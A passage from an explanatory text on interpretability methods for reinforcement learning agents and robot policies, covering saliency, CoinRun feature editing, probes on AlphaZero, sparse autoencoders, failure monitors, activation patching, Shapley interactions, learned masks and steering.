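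In the Amidar case, the saliency map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but inferring from this what the agent had learned would have been a mistake. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and testing them some other way.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, and used a fixed set of frames to track each object's share during training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that estimate the value of each action, ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and a related method, A2C. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played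 about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and score display, which had little saliency, hurt none of the agents. QR-DQN and PPO agents had similar scores in the ordinary game, so their scores alone would not have revealed this weakness.

### Finding objects inside a CoinRun agent

A bright patch over a buzzsaw doesn't show whether the network has detected a hazard, a round shape or a shade of grey. In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers tried to find out by studying a hidden layer of an agent that plays CoinRun. This is the platform game in which another agent, described earlier, learned to run right whether or not there was a coin. The player has to get past buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies to reach a coin, and a program generates each level at random.

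The team used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers for about 2 billion steps. The network had no memory, so the game showed the player's speed as two grey squares in the corner of each picture. The only reward was a fixed bonus for getting the coin, so the value head estimates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

The researchers wanted to know how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributed to that estimate. Let a be the layer's activations and F the part of the network that turns them into a value. The *attribution* for each activation is

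a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

This amounts to raising all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adding up each one's effect along the way. The attributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). The gradient at the end point alone can be misleading. For example, suppose F rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the gradient is 0, but the integral gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, the activation's actual contribution.

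The layer has 32 channels, and the researchers condensed their attributions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. Most patterns were close to a single channel, much as one channel in the maze agent tracks the cheese. The researchers named each pattern by looking at the patches of screen where it was most active. The four strongest corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and anything (player or enemy) moving right. Others corresponded to the ends of platforms, steps and the edges of boxes. Some patterns responded to different things in different parts of the screen. For instance, the coin pattern also responded to a white square in the top left corner that shows the player is moving right at full speed.

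By drawing attributions over the screen, the team could see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate in each frame of a game. The agent failed about one level in 200, and the reason was usually clear. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far right in mid-air and couldn't avoid the saw when it reappeared.

They also searched for moments when the value estimate jumped for no apparent reason, and found what they called hallucinations. In one frame the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the coin pattern responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw pattern responded to the player, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background. Each error lasted one frame and didn't affect the agent's actions.

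All of this depends on the names being right, so the team tested two of them by editing the weights. If v is the pattern for buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

(I here is the identity matrix). This removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If the pattern really is how the network detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and be otherwise normal. The team ran each version on 10,000 levels:

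| Levels failed because of | Original | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold, and no other kind of failure became more common. The second edit had a slightly less selective effect, probably because enemies can turn around. These results are much better evidence than a heat map, because the edits tested a prediction that could have been wrong.

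The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, and the edit produced only about 39% of that increase in failures. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and repeating the procedure never raised this share much above half.

Attributions can also have the wrong sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate is the same whenever both are present, but in the second case the wall gets a negative attribution.

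### Does varied training make agents easier to read?

The team could find readable features only in that one layer, which detects objects. CoinRun rearranges objects at random, but its textures and rules vary little. This led the team to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, which says that a network develops readable features at a given level of description only if its training varied enough at that level, and that it usually does develop them when this condition is met. The reasoning is that a network trained on little variety can memorise shortcuts, and there is no reason for those to match human concepts.

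To test this they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
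| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, the maze agent may lack interpretable features that distinguish the cheese from the corner, because its training varied the walls a great deal but gave it little reason to represent the two separately.

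### Linear probes

The CoinRun team had to look at what activated a feature and guess its name. A *linear probe* works in the other direction. The researcher picks a concept, such as "the king is in danger", and tests whether a simple formula can read it off the activations:

prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations in one layer, w is a list of weights that belong to the probe and not to the agent, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability. The researcher runs the agent on many positions for which the concept's value c is known, and picks the w and b that minimise

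average of (prediction − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

The penalty on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, pushes most of the weights to zero. Without it, the probe could fit its training examples by chance, because a layer can have thousands of activations. The probe should be judged by its accuracy on positions it hasn't seen.

Without a baseline, even a very accurate probe may not show that a network has computed a concept. For example, a chess network's input includes an 8-by-8 grid with a 1 wherever a given side has a bishop. To detect whether that side still has both bishops, a probe can sum the grid and subtract 1.5, which gives a positive result for two bishops and a negative one for fewer (ignoring the rare pawn that becomes a bishop). This works on the raw input, so finding the same concept in layer 15 would not show that the network had computed anything.

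McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore trained every probe on the raw input as well. In a second control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the activations weren't so numerous that a probe could fit anything. They studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search. The network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, and it learned chess only by playing itself, so it couldn't have picked up human ideas from human games. For concepts, they used the parts of the handwritten scoring formula in the chess program Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and features of pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 human games.

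The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in training. Because the positions and the fitting procedure never changed, any improvement in the probes' accuracy had to come from the network. A probe measures how well a simple formula can read a concept from a layer's activations. Later layers can make information about the board easier to read this way, but they can't add information that the input lacks.

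Many concepts were easier to read from the hidden layers than from the input. Many of these appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run followed nearly the same course. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from the concepts. Early in training, material (the count of pieces) explained most of the estimate, while king safety and mobility became important only much later. The match with human concepts was incomplete, and the researchers state that their method finds correlations and can't show what causes the network's choices.

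### Concepts that people did not already have

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract chess ideas that human players lack from AlphaZero, using its search as well as its network. For a given position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with the lines it rejected, and looked for the sparsest vector v for which v · z is higher in the chosen line at every depth. Such a vector may represent what makes the chosen line better. On concepts that already had labels, the same optimisation worked well for the presence of particular pieces (99% of its constraints held on new positions in one late layer) and less well for Stockfish's concepts (76%).

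Most candidates were useless because they applied to only one position or repeated something familiar. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each one could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether the vector was easier to build from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on human games, and removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Roughly 17 in every thousand candidates would survive both filters.

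Finally, the researchers turned the concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions with the same concepts. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fight is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

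The result is striking even with a sample of only four grandmasters, because it suggests that the vectors picked out something general enough for a person to learn. It is weaker as an explanation of AlphaZero, because the grandmasters learned from example positions without needing to put the concept into words, and a player can come to agree with AlphaZero's moves for reasons that differ from AlphaZero's.

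### Why "decodable" does not mean "used"

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for "cheese to the left" and one for the colour of the walls, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A probe on the earlier layer will recover the wall colour perfectly, but the colour won't affect the agent's move. Such information can remain in a network because nothing removed it, or because the value head uses it and the policy doesn't.

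A probe may also detect a different concept from the one intended. In the maze agent's training, the direction of the cheese and the direction of the corner were nearly always the same, so a probe for the first would score well even if the network represented only the second. Testing the probe on mazes with the cheese away from the corner would reveal the error, but researchers would have to think of running that test.

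In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) found a feature in the robot policy π0.5 that reliably indicated that the arm was about to move in the +x direction. When they forced the feature to stay on, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%. Naming the feature after the +x movement correctly described what it predicted, but not its effect on the arm. Probes trained with labels had the same problem. Only changing the activations could have revealed this, and the next section covers such experiments.

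### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for features without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network trained on the agent's activations, and it rests on the assumption from the discussion of superposition, that only a few features are active at once. An encoder turns the activations x into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero. A decoder rebuilds x by adding up directions uᵢ, one per feature:

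f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features.

In the last section's example of three features sharing two neurons, an SAE with the right three directions would perfectly rebuild the activations when one feature was present, but would rebuild them at half their size when two were. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the size of features. If a single feature has a true size of 1 and the SAE's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest features.

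*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a small transformer agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets by shape. One of two hidden rules decides which shape goes where, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. It follows the sensible strategy of trying a move that fits one rule and switching to the other if the game rejects it. One SAE feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is using it to test which rule applies.

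For each bucket, Tan and colleagues collected the features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that the agent chose that bucket at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. Whenever the agent chose a bucket, at least one of these features was active. But when any of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature added its own false positives. They had also trained the SAE to predict the agent's actions, so it isn't surprising that some of its features correspond to actions.

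### SAEs on robots

Most of the 2026 work of this kind concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, but they act step by step in an environment, and their failures are easy to see.

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to explain failures as well as detect them. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named an SAE feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and kept the name only if this still held in new episodes. On OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, no individual neurons or random directions met this standard. A simple monitor tracked how long each named feature had been on and how often it switched on and off, and raised an alarm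 when the pattern looked unlike a successful attempt. If "gripper closing next" comes on while "gripper near bowl" stays off, the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

In simulation, this worked very well as an alarm. Alarms are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For π0.5, the named features reached 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations, and produced half as many false alarms. They were much worse at explaining failures. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the monitor's record, and for OpenVLA it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On a physical robot, the main monitors could not be distinguished from chance, partly because the operator cut off attempts that were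 failing within about two seconds.

An alarm is more useful if it comes early enough to act on. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, located the *point of no return* in OpenVLA's failed attempts, after which it almost never recovered, by restarting the model from saved moments. Failure predictions using only data from before that point had an AUROC of 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, so this doesn't establish that the SAE helped. A less sensitive alarm setting caught 33% of failures in time, with false alarms on 14% of successes, while a more sensitive one caught 88%, with false alarms on 64%.

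This is far from 0.991, though the policies and tasks also differ. On π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor typically raised its alarm ten steps after the failure had begun, and detecting a failure already under way is easier than predicting one. Part of Rogers and colleagues' signal may also come from recognising hard tasks. OpenVLA succeeded only 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove, so any feature that responds to moka pots will look like a sign of failure.

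In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose features by their timing. They found the key moments of each task, such as a grasp or a release, using only the path of the robot's gripper. They grouped similar moments into events and scored each feature on whether it spiked or switched on or off at those events. Then they set the top features to zero, one at a time, and ran the robot in simulation. Timing was a better guide to a feature's importance than overall activity. Removing the features chosen by timing lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing the most active features lowered it only to 63.5% and removing random ones made no difference.

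The same procedure gave quite different results on π0.5, which has two parts. In the part that processes images and language, removing the top-scoring features one at a time left the average success rate at 94% or higher, close to the normal 97%. In the part that produces movements, removing almost any top-scoring feature reduced the success rate nearly to zero, whichever scoring method Jin and colleagues used. Neither result identifies a feature responsible for a particular event.

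### How good is the dictionary?

Jin and colleagues also tested how well the robot performed when they replaced the agent's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, a check that many SAE studies leave out. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build up until the arm stalls. With π0.5, which produces continuous movements, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tried. An SAE can therefore capture nearly all the variance in the activations and still miss something that the agent needs.

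Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that several tests in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs in language-model research, are unreliable. Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. One test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether deleting a few features damages one concept and spares related ones. At one common setting, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from a single run of each.

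Chanin also scored SAEs as they trained. At some settings, scores on this test and on Spurious Correlation Removal fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The remaining tests broadly agreed on very different SAEs but hardly agreed on similar ones, which designers of new SAEs usually need to compare. The most dependable test, which trains probes on SAE features across 113 datasets instead of the original version's five, still struggled to separate close variants.

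## Attributing behaviour to internal parts by changing them

A probe can show that a network carries information about the cheese, and a sparse autoencoder can suggest which part carries it. To find out whether that part affects the mouse's move, researchers change it and run the network again. When the CoinRun team edited out the buzzsaw pattern, the agent started hitting buzzsaws. Most causal methods are variations on that experiment. They differ mainly in what replaces the original activations, and this choice limits what researchers can conclude.

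### Removing a part

*Ablation* cancels a part's contribution. The simplest kind, zero ablation, sets the part's activations to 0, but 0 isn't always neutral. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on every picture, and later layers rely on that constant. Setting it to 0 could change every move, even though the unit carries no information about the maze. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many pictures, which in this case correctly changes nothing. But the average can be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is 0 when the cheese is on the left and 10 when it is on the right may average 5.

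Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value from a run on another picture, so each value, taken individually, is one the network does produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for resampling because replacing activations with zeros or means can take a network too far from any activations it could really have.

### Activation patching

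Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure for language models, and it carries over to the maze agent. Take a "clean" picture with the cheese down the left branch of a junction, and a "corrupted" picture of the same maze with the cheese down the right branch. Run the network on both, and record all the activations and a score, such as the logit for left minus the logit for right. Then run the corrupted picture again, but overwrite one part's activations with those from the clean run. The normalised effect is

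effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the score is 3 on the clean picture, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 3/4. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Both pictures have the same walls, so this experiment finds parts that respond to the position of the cheese. It misses parts that respond only to the walls, even though the mouse needs those parts too. The researcher would need a pair of pictures with different walls to find them.

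*Denoising* copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite experiment, *noising*, copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the part is necessary. The natural score for noising is the share of the behaviour lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, scales its results similarly, so 1.0 means the patch completely removed the model's preference for one answer.

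Denoising and noising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not, because the corrupted input still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising a late part can therefore be sufficient to restore the behaviour even if that part doesn't do most of the computation.

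The choice of score also matters. With two possible actions, raising the difference between their logits by 2 takes the favoured action's probability from 27% to 73% if the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. Heimersheim and Nanda usually trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can mislead. A corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the network will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial repair.

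### When two units share the credit

Suppose that units A and B both affect whether the mouse turns left. The score is 1 if it turns left and 0 if it doesn't. Both units are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. There are at least three ways they could combine, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call OR, AND and ADDER gates:

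| | OR: either suffices | AND: both needed | ADDER: each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only A on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with only B on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share lost by removing A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Share restored by A alone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

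The values for B are the same as for A. As with the backup parts described earlier, removing just one unit of an OR gate has no effect, so both units look irrelevant. Removing just one unit of an AND gate destroys the behaviour, so each unit appears to account for 100% of it, and the total is 200%.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit so that it always adds up to the whole effect. Imagine switching the units on one at a time, and credit each with the change in score when its turn comes. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the OR case, whichever unit comes first gets all the credit. In the AND case, whichever comes last gets it. Each unit is first half the time and last half the time, so it ends up with 0.5 either way. With only two units, the formula is

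φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B)]

where v is the score with the named units on. The first bracket is what denoising A restores and the second is what noising A removes, so the Shapley value is the average of the two experiments.

That average is fair, but it hides the difference between the mechanisms. Someone who wants to stop the mouse turning left has to disable both units in the OR case and only one in the AND case, and a value of 0.5 doesn't tell them which. The *interaction* does:

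I = v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between units is negative when they can replace each other, positive when they depend on each other, and zero when their effects add. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require the score for every combination of units, and 26 units have about 67 million combinations.

### Interactions in a trained network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this interaction in real language models, treating one attention head as A and everything that bypasses it as B. They prove that the effect of noising a head equals the effect of denoising it plus the interaction, as the table also shows. They also reexamined GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences, where earlier researchers had found backup heads by disabling whole groups of heads at once.

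One of the heads that copy the right name restored 2.58 points of logit difference when denoised, the most of any head. Its interaction was −2.28, so noising it reduced the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had almost no effect when denoised by themselves, but all nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when noised. Ranking heads by either experiment alone therefore misses some that matter.

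Groups of heads also interact, so the damage from removing a circuit depends partly on what the rest of the network does without it. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is present but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

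These problems are easy to miss when testing the methods. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small networks compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method could do very well on those networks and still fail on a trained agent.

Patching one part at a time may not reveal an interaction at all. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a unit B that receives its input from A, so that normally b = ma + c. Let a₀ be A's activation in the clean run. Patching A makes B move with it, so b − ma − c stays at 0. Patching B leaves A where it was, so a − a₀ stays at 0. The network's score could therefore include the term

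(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

and neither experiment would detect it. Only patching A and B together would. If the score can be any cubic polynomial in the activations, patching one unit at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of that class untested with two units, and 71% with five.

Those figures are for idealised connections, and the practical effect can be small. Kadu and colleagues tested a connection in the same GPT-2 circuit directly by changing an earlier head and then remeasuring the effect of a name-copying head. The effect typically changed by only 2.6%, a result they call exploratory. Together with the large interactions elsewhere in the circuit, this suggests that researchers need to measure interactions rather than assume their size.

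### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the network per part. For the 128 channels in one layer of the maze network, this means 128 runs for every pair of pictures, and large models have far more parts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the score M:

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

Here δ is the difference between a part's activations in the two runs. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activations. If the score is M = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and δ is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

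The estimates can be poor. In one comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and overstated them on average by a factor of about two. They can also miss important parts. *AtP* (2024) explains that this happens when a part's direct and indirect effects on the output cancel in the gradient, or when attention is so strongly fixed on one place that a tiny change has no effect, although a full patch would. According to Chen and colleagues, the method also misses OR gates in noising experiments, because a small change to one unit makes no difference while the other is on.

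Two papers from 2026 make the estimates easier to correct. *When Attribution Patching Lies* finds that most of the error comes from the curvature of the score, which one extra gradient-like computation can estimate. In the example above, the curvature term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the difference between the estimate and the true effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses the fact that errors can be concentrated in a few places. In one GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80% of the error, so a researcher could patch those exactly and use estimates for the rest.

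### Learned masks and the memory of DreamerV3

Instead of scoring parts one by one, researchers can search for a small set of parts that reproduces the behaviour together. They multiply each weight or connection by a mask value m between 0 and 1, leave the network's own weights alone, and train the mask values to minimise

loss = D(full network, masked network) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

D measures how much the two networks' outputs differ, and the penalty favours masks that switch more parts off. At the end, the method rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses a version of this method to find circuits that are faithful (they reproduce the model's output) and as small as possible.

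The search will miss one unit of an OR gate, as the two-unit example shows. Let D be 1 when the mouse stops turning left and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 0.1. With an AND gate, keeping both units gives a loss of 0.2 and keeping fewer gives at least 1, so the search correctly keeps both. With an OR gate, keeping both also gives 0.2, but keeping just one gives 0.1, so the search drops one and returns a circuit that is sufficient but incomplete. Chen and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising versions of a search. If both have found everything they can, connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

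*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) studies a model-based reinforcement learning agent with a recurrent memory. Sobotka used learned masks to search for the parts of the agent that store information and act on it, and found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. These subnetworks appeared early in training. Sobotka also used them to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

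This is strong evidence that a tiny part of the network is *sufficient* for the task, but not that the part is *necessary*, because the other 99.84% might contain another copy of the ability. To show that the subnetwork is necessary, a researcher would have to remove it and show that the agent fails.

Sobotka's masks also improved versions of the agent that had not finished training, which makes the masks harder to interpret. A mask that improves an agent removes parts that were hurting its performance, as well as isolating a computation the agent already relied on. Because the mask values are themselves trained, some of the masked network's skill may come from that training.

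### Training an agent to have separate parts

If behaviour is spread across a network, it may be easier to train a tidier one. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small agents with PPO on three grid tasks. In one the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, another was a three-dimensional version of this, and in the third it had to go to the correct one of two keys. They gave each neuron a position in space and added a penalty on the policy network's weights:

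penalty = λ Σ log( (d − s)|w| + 1 )

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, and s is a constant that sets how much distance matters. The penalty is larger for long connections than for short ones, so training tends to produce small clusters of neurons that connect mostly to one another. During training, the program also swapped the positions of neurons when this shortened important connections. After training, an automatic method divided each network into modules using its connections and the correlations between its neurons' activations.

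The modules corresponded to directions of movement. Soligo and colleagues tested this by disabling a module, setting all its parameters to −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional task, and vertical moves by 95% in a key task. The separation was less clear in a network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

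Flipping the signs of a module's parameters makes its instructions wrong, while disabling the module removes them. In the three-dimensional network, disabling a module lowered the average return by 36%, and flipping its signs lowered it by 73%. In the key task, the unedited agent's up and down moves led to success 37 times as often as failure. With the module disabled, they led to success 9 times as often as failure, and with its signs flipped, they led to failure 103 times as often as success.

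These modules are largely necessary for movement along their own axes, but the experiments don't test whether any one module is sufficient. In the obstacle tasks, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, which suggests that the other modules kept working normally.

The penalty lowered returns by 11–13% in the obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task, at the point where modules appeared. The method explains only agents trained with the penalty. An ordinary agent may solve the same task without a separate part for each direction. The method can still be useful for finding flaws. A Pong agent trained with the penalty formed only one module, but its remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a substitute for the ball's. When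 Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent from the observations and retrained the agent, it played almost as well.

OpenAI researchers have applied a related idea to language models by training them with most of their weights at zero, which gives much simpler circuits (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

### A Minecraft agent with an "attack" head

*Mining the Diamond Miner*, an early study from 2023, shows what can happen without such training. It found an attention head in Video PreTraining (VPT), a large agent that plays Minecraft, that encodes the "attack" action, which players use to chop wood and mine stone. Ablating the head didn't markedly affect the agent's performance, so the head is correlated with attacking but may not be necessary for it. The head might be irrelevant, or it might be one input to an OR gate whose other input is enough to maintain the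 agent's performance. Ablating one head can't distinguish these possibilities.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) later found that, while making a diamond pickaxe, the same agent attends to the last four frames and to several key frames further back in its six-second memory. They suggest that this could help it act coherently over time. The attention pattern is only correlational evidence for this, and removing the key frames from memory would be one way to test it.

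### Steering robots

*Steering* adds a chosen direction v, usually multiplied by a strength α, to the activations, or overwrites some activations with fixed values. The edit to channel 55 of the maze network was an example. A successful steer shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it that way.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered robots using words the models had learned before they were trained to control movement. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the model's running state. The researchers identified the words that each vector would make more probable, and collected neurons for concepts such as "fast", "slow" and "up". They then held a group of 10 or 20 of these neurons at a constant value while the robot worked.

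In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28% further per step, on average, when the "fast" neurons were activated than when the "slow" ones were. The effect ranged from almost nothing to very large across settings. Activating "up" neurons in only the early layers barely moved the arm upwards, while activating them in only the late layers worked nearly as well as activating them in all layers.

They also tested a related model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm, after training it on unlabelled demonstrations that varied in height or speed. Steering with "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering with "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the robot's usual movements were already high and fast. Forcing random neurons on also had little effect, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have lowered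 or slowed the arm. Steering worked better than adding the words to the written instruction.

Changing the "low" and "slow" neurons was therefore sufficient to shift the robot's behaviour, but the experiments do not show whether these neurons are necessary for low or slow movement in normal use. Häon and colleagues also note that a group may mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

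### One action or a whole episode

To measure speed, Häon and colleagues calculated what the robot would do at each step under every kind of steering, but the robot carried out only the unsteered action. Like replaying the original pictures to an edited maze agent, this isolates the effect on single actions but doesn't show how a steered robot would behave over a whole task. In the height experiment, the robot did carry out the steered movements.

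An edit's effect on a single action can be much larger or smaller than its effect on the whole episode. Suppose an edit makes the mouse step the wrong way once, and the unedited network then turns it round. The mouse still reaches the cheese, only two steps later, so on a 20-step route the return falls from 9.80 to 9.78. Suppose instead that an edit lowers the probability of the best action from 0.9 to 0.8 at every step. The change at each junction is small, but the chance of following the best route for all 20 steps falls from 12% to about 1%.

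In a recurrent agent, an edit at one step can persist in memory, so it may affect moves much later even if the agent's next action is the same. Researchers therefore need to state how long the edit lasts as well as what they measured.

### Activations the network never produces

An edit can also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this happens easily, even when each replacement value is normal on its own. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same thing happens with almost any shape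 except a box lined up with the axes.

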